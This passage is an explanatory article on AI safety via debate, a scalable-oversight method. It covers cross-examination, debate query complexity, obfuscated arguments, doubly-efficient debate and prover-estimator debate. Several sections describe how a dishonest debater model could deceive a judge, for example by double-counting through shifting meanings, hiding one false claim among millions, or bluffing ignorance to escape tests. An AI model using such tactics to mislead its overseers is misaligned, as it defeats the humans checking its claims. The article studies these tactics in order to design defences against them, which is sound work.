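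Theorem 5.4 is the only one of the single-prover results that doesn't require robustness, but it doesn't suit human oracles well because the oracle has to agree exactly with a low-degree polynomial. Alice commits to a polynomial G that encodes the questions and a polynomial F that encodes the answers. The judge picks a random field element u and checks that F(u) is the oracle's answer to G(u). One check is enough because two different low-degree polynomials rarely agree at a random point. However, G(u) is almost never a real question, so the lawyer can't answer it, just as in step 4 of Shamir's protocol. Chen and colleagues explicitly allow the parties to query the oracle at any field element. A database such as a copy of the web could meet this condition, because whoever holds all its contents can calculate the polynomial's values, but the judge would have to trust whoever does the calculation.

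Robustness is more promising. Chen and colleagues argue that people make mistakes, so an output that flips when a few human answers change isn't very meaningful. That is reasonable for questions about what is true of most cases. If 70% of 10,000 customer-service replies are polite, Alice would have to falsify about 2,000 answers to make most look impolite.

But their own opening example is a legal contract in which every passage has to be right. If the contract has 1,000 passages, one changed answer turns "acceptable" into "unacceptable", so ε must be below 0.1%, and the judge has to ask about nearly every passage. Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as taking the majority answer from several people, could make many tasks robust. It doesn't help here, because with five lawyers for each passage there are 5,000 answers, and Alice needs to falsify only three of them, or 0.06%,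 to hide a bad passage. Majority votes protect against random mistakes, but Alice chooses where to lie. The paper lists how to turn redundancy into robustness in the formal sense among its open questions.

When a computation is robust, the judge may not need a prover. Guan and colleagues tested their protocol with the digit classifier from the 2018 debate experiment as the oracle. The computation ran the classifier on up to 67 million random six-pixel views of an image to determine whether a majority looked like a given digit. The judge needed only about 80 queries, with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. But Guan and colleagues had selected 50 images with a clear majority, and they acknowledge that the judge could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about as many views. A prover becomes useful when the computation processes the answers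 further, or when earlier answers determine later questions. In the second case, robustness is harder to achieve because one early answer can change everything after it. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

The answers to many questions that matter for safety depend on a single detail. If a program of 100,000 lines contains one malicious line, checking 120 lines at random finds it about 0.1% of the time. In a debate, Bob can point to the line if he can find it and has an incentive to report it.

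## How much of a debate must the judge check?

If Bob can point to the one malicious line in a program, the judge needs to read only that line. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano published a more general method based on this idea, called cross-examination. Alice commits to a whole argument or computation, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation is too long to write down, Bob can question separate copies of Alice that can't see each other's answers. Alice loses if the copies contradict each other, so she has to behave as though she had written everything down.

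### Questioning copies of a debater

The method came out of debates between people about physics puzzles, in which dishonest debaters often avoided being caught by changing what their words meant. Suppose Alice claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. She says three are between 0 and 5 and two are between 5 and 10. If Bob attacks the first count, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he attacks the second, she lists 5 and 7. Each list looks right by itself, but she has counted 5 twice.

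Before choosing what to attack, Bob asks a copy of Alice whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says yes, the ranges overlap, and Bob attacks the way Alice added the counts. If it says no, he attacks the second count because it should be one. The copy doesn't know which attack is coming, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination also extends what debate can decide under optimal play from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. It is like NP, but the proof may be exponentially long. NEXP contains PSPACE, and most computer scientists believe it is larger.

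For example, imagine a network of 2¹⁰⁰ nodes, each with a 100-bit name, and a small circuit that says whether any two nodes are linked. Can we give every node one of three colours so that no two linked nodes match? A colouring is a list of about 10³⁰ colours, which nobody could write down or read. But a debate about it can be short:

1. Alice claims that a valid colouring exists.
2. Bob names two linked nodes, u and v.
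3. One copy of Alice gives the colour of u, and another gives the colour of v.
4. The judge runs the circuit to confirm that the nodes are linked, and Alice loses if the colours match.

If valid colourings exist, every copy can work out the alphabetically first one and answer from it, so the copies agree without communicating. If none exists, any fixed list of answers gives some pair of linked nodes the same colour, and Bob names that pair. Alice could have her copies answer at random, but then Bob can ask several of them about the same node and show the judge that they disagree. The two questions must go to separate copies, because a copy that heard both could always name two different colours.

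A polynomial-time procedure can turn any NEXP question into a colouring question of this kind, so the example covers the whole class. If a link between two nodes depends on a person's opinion, the judge asks the person about that pair, so he never needs an answer to an artificial question.

The mathematics predates AI debate. In *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995) studied games whose players, like Alice's copies, can't remember their own earlier moves. Feigenbaum (1998) explains in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* that such games decide exactly the problems in NEXP if the player who claims "yes" forgets and the opponent doesn't. If both players remember everything they have seen, but each can hide moves from the other, the games decide only problems in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential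 time.

The result assumes that Bob can predict how Alice's copies will answer and search an astronomical number of pairs for a bad one. Barnes and Christiano also worried about training, because a dishonest Alice would want her copies to be unpredictable to Bob but still agree with each other. They suspected that the resulting game has no equilibrium.

### Counting the bits a judge reads

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses cross-examination to reduce how much the judge must read. In this version Alice writes everything down, so Bob doesn't need to question copies. The debate is over the value of a function f that takes n bits of input and outputs 0 or 1. The debaters know the input and take turns writing bits. The judge then reads some bits of the input and the transcript, choosing each one based on what he has read so far, and names a winner.

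The debate query complexity of f, written DQC(f), is the number of bits the judge must read, in the worst case, to reach the true answer when the debater defending it plays well. This count includes bits of both the input and the transcript. The transcript can be any length.

Theorem 6 of the paper is that if a circuit with s gates computes f, and each gate has two inputs, then DQC(f) ≤ log s + 3. (Logarithms here are to base 2.) Suppose Alice claims that the output is 0:

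1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob writes the number of one gate, either because its value doesn't follow from its two inputs or because it is the output gate and Alice has given it the value 1.
3. The judge reads Bob's number, which takes log s bits, and then Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs, which take three more.

If the output is 0, Alice writes the true values and Bob has no error to point to. If it is 1, she either writes 1 at the output gate and loses immediately, or writes 0 there, which makes at least one of her values false. Bob then points to the first false value in the order of the computation. The inputs to that gate are correct, so the false value can't follow from them.

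Suppose the question is whether the string 1011 contains an odd number of 1s. One gate compares the first two bits and outputs 1 because they differ. Another compares the last two and outputs 0 because they match. A third compares those results and outputs 1, for "odd". To claim "even", Alice might write 0 for all three gates. Bob points to the first gate, and the judge sees that its inputs are 1 and 0, so its value should be 1.

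The judge reads five bits in this example, one more than the string contains. But for long strings, the judge reads only a small fraction of the input. For a string of 2²⁰ bits (about a million), the circuit has just under 2²⁰ gates, and the judge reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits.

### Why the judge can't read much less

The first position a judge reads is fixed, the second can be either of two, depending on the value he has just seen, the third can be any of four, and so on. Over all possible debates, a judge who reads ℓ bits can therefore look at no more than 2^ℓ − 1 different positions. If the answer can depend on any of the n input bits, all n must be among those positions. Otherwise, changing a bit he never looks at could change the right answer without changing his verdict. So he must read more than log n bits. For the million-bit string, he must read at least 21 bits, so the 23-bit debate is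 within two bits of the best possible.

Letting the judge toss coins does little to reduce how much he must read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge who may be wrong up to a third of the time must still read at least log n − 3 bits in the worst case.

An older result seems to contradict this, but it counts the judge's reading differently. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) prove that for any PSPACE problem, a judge who tosses coins needs to read only a constant number of bits of the debate, however long the input. That number leaves out the input, which the judge may read in full, whereas the 2026 paper counts every bit of the input he reads. The 1995 debaters also write in an error-correcting code that makes a lie visible almost everywhere. Building the code requires the judge's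 check as an explicit formula, so the method has the same difficulty with human judgement as Shamir's single-prover proof.

### Everything debate can decide

The main theorem of the 2026 paper is that the problems a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits (at most a constant times log n) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. The suffix "/poly" means the judge also receives a polynomial amount of trusted advice, which may depend on the length of the question but not on the question itself.

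One half of the proof starts from the 2018 theorem that debate decides all of PSPACE. There, the judge reads the whole transcript and does a polynomial-time calculation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have Alice do the calculation for him and write down every gate, and Bob points to a mistake. If the calculation needs m gates, the judge now reads log m + 3 bits. The other half assumes that the judge reads at most a·log n bits. He can then look at no more than nᵃ positions, so the debaters can drop every round he would never read, leaving a debate of polynomial length. His plan for what to read next fits in a polynomial-size table, which he receives as the advice.

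According to the paper's conclusion, about 20 queries are enough for a million-bit input, regardless of how complex the problem is. That is too strong, because the constant factor in the number of queries depends on the problem. With this method, the judge reads 43 bits if his original calculation takes n² gates and 63 bits if it takes n³, though both numbers are still very small.

### A link to circuit lower bounds

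The bound also connects debate to the old problem of proving that a specific function needs a large circuit. If someone proved that judging a certain NP problem requires checking at least log n + 6 bits, Theorem 6 would give log n + 6 ≤ log s + 3, so every circuit for the problem would need at least 8n gates. When the paper appeared in February 2026, the best lower bound for a specific function was about 5n.

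*OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November an OpenAI model proved a stronger circuit lower bound. The model showed that a circuit for deciding whether all n items in a list are different needs a number of gates that grows at least as fast as n multiplied by some power of log n. For long enough lists, this exceeds any fixed multiple of n, including 8n. But the result doesn't give a lower bound for debate. A lower bound for debate implies one for circuits, but the converse fails because a function can need very large circuits and still have a debate that is easy to judge, as many problems in PSPACE probably do.

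### Three different costs

Debate query complexity measures only how much the judge reads. It does not include the length of the transcript or the debaters' computation, either of which can be very large even when the judge reads little.

| Debate | Bits the judge reads | Length of the transcript | Debaters' computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even number of 1s among 2²⁰ bits | 23 | about a million bits | about a million gates |
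| Primes up to 2⁹², if the judge's own calculation takes a billion gates | about 33 | about a billion bits | about 7 × 10¹³ steps for one count |
| Three-colouring 2¹⁰⁰ nodes, with cross-examination | about 200 | about 200 bits | a search over colourings of 10³⁰ nodes |

The judge can need to read more bits when the transcript is shorter. In a circuit of AND and OR gates, the debaters can trace one path back from the output. If Alice claims that an AND gate outputs 0, she points to an input that she says is 0. If she claims that an OR gate outputs 0, Bob points to an input that he says is 1. The path ends at a bit of the original input, which the judge looks up. For a circuit with a million gates arranged in 1,000 layers, this transcript is 1,000 bits long, and the judge reads all of it plus one input bit. If Alice instead writes down the output of every gate, the transcript grows to about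 a million bits, but the judge reads only 23.

In *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, Drucker improved the sound-bite construction so that the transcript's length only slightly exceeds the size of the circuit that defines the original debate, while the judge still reads a constant number of bits.

The debaters' work is the hardest part of a debate to reduce. When Alice writes out a circuit's values, Bob can find any error by rechecking the gates one at a time, which takes about as much work as running the circuit. The 2026 theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge can read only a logarithmic amount of the debate when the debaters' power is limited.

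In an example from Li and colleagues, Alice divides a claim into 99 subclaims, divides each of those into 99 more, and continues for four levels in total, which produces about 96 million small questions for a person. An existing protocol for debaters with limited computing power reduces the number the person must answer to one, but the computing time still grows with the total number of questions.

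### What could one bit of human judgement be?

In a circuit, a bit is the value of a gate whose intended function is known in advance. A natural-language debate has no obvious equivalent. We could count the characters the judge reads, the statements he looks at, or the yes-or-no judgements he makes. The oracle model counts judgements, so a question counts as one query even if it is a hundred pages long.

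Suppose Alice writes an argument of a million sentences, about as much text as 200 books, and each sentence follows from two earlier ones. Bob says that sentence 734,512 is wrong. The judge reads that sentence and the two it depends on, perhaps 60 words in all, which takes about 15 seconds. The formal count is 20 bits for Bob's number and one bit for each of the three sentences. A human judge can click on a link instead of reading the number, but he has to understand the 60 words. The part of the count that grows with the length of the argument therefore matters least to him. With a billion sentences, Bob's number would be a few digits longer and the judge would have the same amount to read.

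This works only if three sentences are enough to judge the step. In one of the physics debates, "the iceberg" sometimes included the air trapped inside it and sometimes didn't, and whether a statement was true depended on which meaning the debater intended. If a sentence uses five terms defined elsewhere, and each definition uses five more, the judge may need to read 30 definitions before checking it. Alice could make every sentence self-contained, which would make the transcript longer, or Bob could cross-examine her copies about the one term that matters. Neither approach helps with a step that depends on the whole argument, such as a claim that the evidence is strong enough overall.

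## What can debate guarantee when the debaters have limited computing power?

The debate theorems so far assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power. When computing power is limited, a false argument can win because neither debater can feasibly find its flaw, even if both know it has one. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020).

### A lie that nobody can pin down

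Suppose the question is whether x, a 617-digit number, is prime, and x is the product of two primes of about 309 digits each. Both debaters can quickly discover that x is composite without finding its factors. If p is an odd prime, dividing 2^(p−1) by p always leaves a remainder of 1. For example, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but this calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea, and each trial on a 617-digit number takes only a few thousand multiplications.

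Alice claims that x is prime anyway. A composite number always has a factor no larger than its square root, so she divides the numbers from 2 to √x into a million intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these million claims is false. When Bob picks an interval, she divides it into a million smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. After about 52 rounds a single number is left, and Bob wins only if it is the factor. If he could reliably choose the right interval, he could factor x.

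The example depends on factoring being hard. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who used it in the July 2026 version of the prover-estimator paper, wrote that no polynomial-time algorithm for factoring was known and that the RSA encryption system relies on this. But nobody has proved that such an algorithm is impossible. If someone found one, Bob could identify the false interval, and Alice would need a different hard question to hide a false claim.

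Barnes and Christiano give a general method that doesn't need factoring. To support a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that seems as likely to be true as false. She then claims that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second counts as true, because in logic "if A then F" is true whenever A is false. So exactly one of the two claims is false, but Bob can't tell which. Alice defends each of them in a similar way, using a new unsettled statement each time. After 20 levels she has about a million claims, and the single false one is equally likely to be any of them. A judge who checks 1,000 claims at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

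The problem appeared in the same debates about physics puzzles that had led to cross-examination. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every question they had been studying.

### Why the judge can't side with the doubter

Letting Bob win by saying that one of the claims must be false, even if he doesn't know which, would not solve the problem, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long, honest argument. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that Alice says has a small chance of a flaw and Bob says has a large one. Every step of the honest argument is correct, but so is nearly every step of the dishonest one, so the judge can reliably tell them apart only by checking a large share of the steps.

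In the primes example, an honest Bob can explain that factors are hard to find, so his failure to name the false interval is no evidence that all the intervals are empty. For this reason, Barnes and Christiano don't expect the factoring example to be a problem. In the physics debates, however, they found no feature that distinguished dishonest arguments from honest ones. The honest arguments were also long, and one wrong step could invalidate them. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on a single statement, which they thought was probably unrealistic.

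An honest debater may recognise a suspicious kind of argument only through intuition formed by seeing many examples, and that intuition is difficult to pass on to a judge. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they could not, in a reasonable time, write down an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. A trained model could be in the same position.

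They conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA. This class is like NP, except that the checker may use randomness and has a small chance of error. Without the time limit, debate reaches PSPACE, or NEXP with cross-examination. In the comments on their post, a reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start and then quote from each other's. The reply was that this works and is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but still reaches only MA.

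### Honest debaters with a time limit

Brown-Cohen and colleagues took the same approach in their 2023 proposal, doubly-efficient debate, and proved what it can guarantee. They describe a protocol by three quantities: the time the honest debaters need, the time the judge needs, and the number of questions the judge asks the oracle, which represents people. Let T be the number of steps the task would take if we could trust every step. The honest debaters should need little more time than T, and the number of human judgements should not grow with T.

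The honest debater wins even though the dishonest one still has unlimited time. This partly answers the objection from Chen and colleagues that debate needs two models of equal ability. Here the honest model only needs to be able to carry out the task itself and predict what people would say about each step.

Obfuscation fails because the rules fix the computation in advance as a program or a list of instructions, M, and Alice has to defend a run of M instead of an argument of her own design. If M is the Miller–Rabin test, Alice can't talk about intervals. She has to give the result of each multiplication, and Bob can repeat the multiplications until he finds a wrong result.

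Theorem 5.1 uses the halving method from the 2018 proof. In each round, Alice states what the computer's memory contains halfway through the disputed part of the computation, and Bob picks a half to dispute. The 2018 proof covered exponentially long computations, which honest debaters might have been unable to run, whereas Theorem 5.1 covers a computation of T steps. Alice runs it once and keeps a record. Bob reruns the disputed part in each round, and because that part halves each time, he runs about 2T steps in total. For a computation with a million steps and 1,000 bits of memory, the debate lasts 20 rounds. Bob runs about two million steps, while the judge reads about 20,000 bits, checks one step, and asks a person at most one question.

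The amount the judge must read grows with the program's memory, S, which can be a problem. If the program reviews 500 studies of 50,000 characters each and keeps them all in memory, each of Alice's 20 statements would be 25 million characters long.

Theorem 5.3 uses cross-examination to remove this dependence. As in the circuit debate, Alice writes out the whole run and the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes. The theorem also limits each debater's time to what it takes to run the computation once. The judge's time depends mainly on l, the length of a question to a person.

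Often nobody can supply M in advance, because the user wants the model to find a solution. In that case, Alice first proposes a solution and gives an argument for it, and the two debaters argue about a run of the program that checks both. Theorem 7.1 shows that this covers every problem in NP with a human oracle. The time limit does not include finding the solution, so an honest Alice might search for a good business plan for a long time, or never find one. Once she has a plan and an argument for it, she can defend them with little computation. Theorem 7.2 extends the result to MA, the class that Barnes and Christiano had named as the limit, although the number of human judgements then depends on how sensitive the checking program is to small changes in people's answers.

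### When people disagree

Theorems 5.1 and 5.3 assume that a question always gets the same answer from the oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues then consider what happens when people disagree, using a literature review on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. A researcher gives the model a plan:

1. Search for studies on caffeine and learning in college students.
2. Leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw, and keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks.
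3. Combine the results with a random-effects model, a standard way of averaging studies whose true effects may differ.
4. Measure why the studies differ, using meta-regression.

Reviewers may disagree about whether a study has a "clear" flaw; perhaps three in four would say it does. The oracle in Theorem 6.2 is therefore random, and repeating a query draws a new answer with the same underlying probability.

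The review needs a definite answer before it can continue, and Alice can't be the one to choose it. If there were 20 borderline studies, she could exclude all those that found no benefit, and each exclusion would look reasonable on its own. The 2018 paper had the same difficulty with simulations that involve chance. The new protocol deals with it by making the debaters toss a coin together. At each step:

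1. Alice states the probability that the answer is yes, such as 75% for "this study has a clear flaw".
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. Separate copies give the numbers, so neither can depend on the other.
3. The debaters add the numbers and drop the whole-number part. For 0.62 and 0.85, this gives 0.47. Because 0.47 is below 0.75, the answer is yes, and the review excludes the study.
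4. Bob either lets the review continue or stops the debate because Alice's probability is wrong.

If Bob stops the debate, the judge puts that one question to many people. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins. If Bob never stops the debate, the result of the last step decides who wins.

As long as one of the two numbers is truly random, the result in step 3 is too, so a dishonest debater can't bias it. A dishonest Bob also gains nothing by stopping the debate when a coin toss goes against him, because the judge looks only at Alice's probability, and Alice wins if it is right.

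Small errors in Alice's probabilities can still add up over a long computation. The theorem limits this with a Lipschitz constant, K. If no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability that the whole computation outputs "yes" may change by at most K × δ. If the computation asks one question and repeats the answer, K is 1. For a contract with 1,000 passages that must all be acceptable, K is about 1,000. If every passage is certain to be accepted, the contract always passes, but if each has a 99.9% chance of acceptance, the contract passes 37% of the time.

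The proof treats Alice's stated probabilities as the opinions of a slightly different, imaginary group of people. Except with a small chance of error, Bob's threat to stop the debate keeps a dishonest Alice's probabilities within 1/d of the real group's, where d is 150K. Replacing the real group with the imaginary one therefore changes the probability of the final output by less than 1/150. The original computation gives the right answer more than two-thirds of the time. In the debate, an honest Alice with a true claim wins at least three-fifths of the time, and a dishonest Alice with a false claim wins at most two-fifths of the time against an honest Bob.

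| Theorem | Human answers | Honest debaters' time | Judge's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | fixed | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| 5.3, with cross-examination | fixed | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| 6.2, with cross-examination | random | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

### How many people is a constant?

For fixed answers, O(1) means at most one human judgement. For random answers, O(K²) also does not grow with T, but the constant it hides is enormous. If Bob stops the debate, the published protocol has the judge collect 192 × d² × log 100 answers. The error bound in the proof requires the natural logarithm, so for K = 1 the number is

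192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

These answers are all to the same question, such as whether one caffeine study has a clear flaw. At a minute each, they would take about 166 years of full-time work. The judge needs about 80 million answers when K = 2, and about 20 trillion for the contract, where K = 1,000.

The number is so high because the judge has to detect very small errors. For K = 1, Alice's 75% counts as correct only if it is within 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points, of the share the judge finds. By comparison, an opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

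In many cases, answering every question directly would take people less work than holding a debate. If the review covers 500 studies and needs five judgements on each, people could answer all 2,500 questions themselves with about one eight-thousandth of the labour needed to settle a single dispute. The result would also be right more than two-thirds of the time, compared with the debate's guarantee of three-fifths. With the published constants, a disputed debate saves human labour only if the task involves more than about 20 million × K² questions. Debate would need less labour on average if Bob rarely stopped it. If he stopped one debate in 10,000, people would have to give an average of about 2,000 answers per debate.

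A more careful analysis could lower the constant. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 3.3 million answers give the precision the proof needs. The proof also has some slack, because it shows that an honest Alice with a true claim wins at least 63% of the time, while the theorem guarantees only 60%. Tolerating larger errors would reduce the number of answers most, because that number is inversely proportional to the square of the tolerance. About 920 answers are enough to estimate a share to within five percentage points with 98% confidence. But five-point errors in every step could lower a 67% chance of the right output to 62% if K is 1, and to 47% if K is 4, so this tolerance works only for computations that are not very sensitive.

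The debaters must be similarly precise. An honest Alice has to predict, to within a fraction of a percentage point, what share of people would call a study flawed, or Bob can beat her on that question. The theorem assumes she can, because it gives the debaters access to the same oracle as the judge. In the proof, an honest debater estimates each probability by sampling the oracle more often than the judge does. For a computation of 2,500 steps with K = 1, that is about 54 million samples per step. These would be the model's own predictions, so they would require no human labour, but more samples would not help a model whose predictions were consistently off by one percentage point.

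Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as an open problem and ask whether debaters could work with an oracle that is only approximately correct. They also ask whether debate can work when people are wrong about some questions. Theorem 6.2 doesn't cover such errors, because if 90% of reviewers overlook the same flaw, 90% counts as the correct figure.

### The computer-checked proof

The constants in the 2023 paper differ from those in a separate version of the proof, written in Lean, and the paper recommends trusting the Lean version when in doubt. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the description of the Lean code, reports that Lean has checked the correctness of the protocol in Theorem 6.2, meaning that the right side wins with the required probability. The code counts each party's oracle queries but ignores all other computing time, and it does not cover memory.

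The Lean protocol also differs slightly from the published one. It takes its random numbers from a trusted outside source, so the debaters don't have to toss a coin together. It requires the Lipschitz condition only for the question under debate, whereas the paper requires it for every possible question. This weaker requirement makes the Lean theorem slightly stronger.

Irving (2023) called the theorem fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step" in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, the post announcing the code. A Lean proof rules out mistakes in the derivation, but it can't show that a model predicts human opinion as accurately as the theorem assumes, or that people answer the judge's question independently of one another.

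### The price of a complete argument

In all these theorems, an honest Alice must write out an argument that people could check in full given enough time. T is the length of that argument, which may be much longer than the computation the model used to reach its answer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that writes software. In a doubly-efficient debate, the model would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. A recursive debate requires far less, because the debaters break down only the part they disagree about. For example, Bob says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces what the function does, and Bob disputes the step that calls a library. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that a different version is installed. The judge looks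 up the version number, and nobody has to explain the rest of the program.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) argues that any AI computation can be broken into steps that people can judge, contrary to a common objection. It relies on the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a standard computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and the AI's work are both computations, so a version of the AI's work in human-sized steps should exist and be only polynomially longer. But a polynomial increase can still be very large. If n steps for the AI became n¹⁰⁰ steps for people, a ten-step computation would need 10¹⁰⁰ steps.

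A more realistic worry is that a model learns a rule of thumb from its training data that would take an argument about as long as the data itself to justify to people. The model could then answer a question quickly but could not write out the argument that doubly-efficient debate requires.

### A second oracle for what the model knows

Brown-Cohen and Irving represent the debaters' learned heuristics with a second oracle, alongside the one that represents human judgement. The second oracle can answer every question the human oracle can, and more. Either may return "I don't know". A program can break each question to the debaters' oracle into steps, possibly many, that people can judge.

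Suppose a task takes 1,000 questions to the debaters' oracle, and each of these breaks down into 1,000 human-sized steps. The full argument then has a million steps. A recursive debate would seem to need only 2,000:

1. Alice writes out the 1,000 questions with their answers.
2. Bob points to one answer that he says is wrong.
3. Alice writes out the 1,000 human-sized steps behind that answer.
4. Bob points to one of those steps, and the judge checks it.

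With more levels, the saving would be greater still. Five levels of 1,000 would take 5,000 steps in place of 10¹⁵.

This fails even with two levels. Alice can fill her list with questions for which the debaters' oracle returns "I don't know", and write down answers to them anyway. If one of the 1,000 answers is wrong, Bob can't tell which, so he has to expand them all. That takes a million steps, as many as without the recursion. In the factoring example, the oracle can determine that x is composite, but not whether a given interval contains a factor.

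Brown-Cohen and Irving explored a way for Bob to expose such bluffing. In the factoring case, he chooses two large primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. Bob knows the answer because he chose the primes. If Alice can answer such questions, the copy will get it right, and Bob must then attack one of the steps in her argument. If the copy gets it wrong or doesn't answer, the debate can continue on Bob's question, where he has the advantage.

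This requires that Bob can create a question together with its answer, and that Alice can't distinguish his question from the ones that arise in the debate. Both conditions can fail. If Bob draws his primes from a slightly different range, the copy may notice and admit ignorance only on his question. And some problems are hard to pose with a known answer. Bitcoin miners, for example, search for an input that a scrambling function turns into a number with many leading zeros. If any output were allowed, Bob could pick an input and calculate the output from it. Because the output needs many leading zeros, he can't prepare a solved puzzle without doing the work of solving it.

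In the discussion under the post, a reader asked why the copy shouldn't just answer "I don't know" to Bob's question. The reply was that this answer would count against Alice only if Bob's question were about as hard as hers, and that nobody knew how to state that condition in a useful form. Another comment was that factoring may be an unusual case. When the task is to find the best option, Bob can usually beat a weak answer by searching for longer than Alice did. Developers could therefore run the debate twice, giving each side more computing time in turn, and see whether the verdict changes. A little extra time doesn't help with factoring, because Bob makes no visible progress until he finds the factor.

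According to the reply, a different protocol with better properties would follow. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2025, Bob gives each of Alice's subclaims a probability instead of having to find the flaw.

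## How does prover-estimator debate deal with flaws nobody can locate?

In prover-estimator debate, Alice gains reward only where she can tell that Bob's probabilities for her subclaims are wrong. If she can't find the flaw in her own false argument, she gains almost nothing from it. In earlier protocols, as Buhl and colleagues explain, a dishonest debater could force a draw with an obfuscated argument. The new protocol is designed to make that a losing strategy.

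### The rules, round by round

The first preprint of the protocol, from June 2025, had an error in its main theorem. In the corrected version of July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues fix three numbers before the debate starts: how many times Alice will split a claim (d), how many subclaims each split produces (q), and the stability factor (ρ), which limits how much small errors in the probabilities of subclaims can grow in the claim they support. The debaters also agree on a rule for deciding whether a claim is true from the truth of its subclaims.

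The debate opens with three steps:

1. Alice answers the question with yes or no.
2. Bob gives a probability that the right answer is yes.
3. A trusted random draw turns Bob's probability into a yes or a no. If the result matches Alice's answer, she receives 1/ρ^(d+1).

The rounds are then numbered from d down to 1. Each round is about a single claim, and the first claim is that the right answer is yes.

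1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a joint distribution, meaning a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. Three subclaims have eight combinations.
4. A trusted draw picks one combination, and the agreed rule turns it into a verdict on the claim. Alice gains or loses according to the formula below.
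5. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round. Bob's probability for it is the one that his joint distribution implies.

In round 0, Alice again says in which direction Bob is wrong, and a person's judgement of the last subclaim replaces the random draw. A fresh copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the piece of the argument that the person reads, so Alice can't tailor it to the path the debate took.

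Her reward in round k is

ρ^(−k) × s × (v − p).

Here p is Bob's earlier probability for the claim, and v is 1 if the verdict is "true" and 0 if "false". The value of s is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob loses whatever Alice gains. If Bob gave a claim 90%, Alice said this was too high, and his distribution over the subclaims then implies only 60%, she gains 0.3 × ρ^(−k) on average. She is betting that Bob's estimates will contradict each other or, in the last round, that a person will contradict him.

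### Why the rewards grow

The factor ρ^(−k) makes each round worth ρ times as much as the one before. This stops Bob from hiding a large error about the main claim in many small errors about the subclaims.

Suppose a museum asks whether a painting is by Vermeer. Alice says yes and offers five lines of evidence: the pigments, the canvas, the signature, the brushwork and the ownership records. Under the agreed rule, the answer is yes if at least three hold up, and all five do. There is one split and ρ is 2, so the opening draw is worth 1/4, the round with the split 1/2, and the last round 1. If Bob gives a probability of 100% throughout, Alice earns 1/4 from the opening draw and nothing later.

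Bob tries to lose less by giving the painting a probability of only 60%, which cuts Alice's average gain from the opening draw to 0.15. She says that 60% is too low. If he then gives the correct probabilities for the five lines of evidence, they imply 100% for the painting, and she gains ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.20. His total loss is then 0.35, compared with 0.25 if he had been honest.

Bob could avoid the 0.20 by staying consistent. He says there is a 40% chance that three of the five lines of evidence, chosen at random, are wrong. This implies 60% for the painting, so neither player scores in that round. But each line now has only a 76% probability of being right. Alice picks the pigments and says that 76% is too low. The judge confirms that the pigments are right, and she gains 1 × (1 − 0.76) = 0.24. Bob has lost 0.39.

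Bob reduced his error from 40 percentage points to 24 by passing it down. When ρ is 2, stability guarantees that at least one subclaim has at least half of the error, and the next round is worth twice as much, so he gains nothing by delaying. If every round were worth the same, he could tell an outright lie at the top and shrink it to errors of about a tenth of a percentage point over ten splits. The proof that an honest Alice always comes out ahead extends this calculation to any number of rounds.

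### One false subclaim among ten

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer can't say where, and the programmer may not know either. Integer factoring has the same structure and is easier to quantify.

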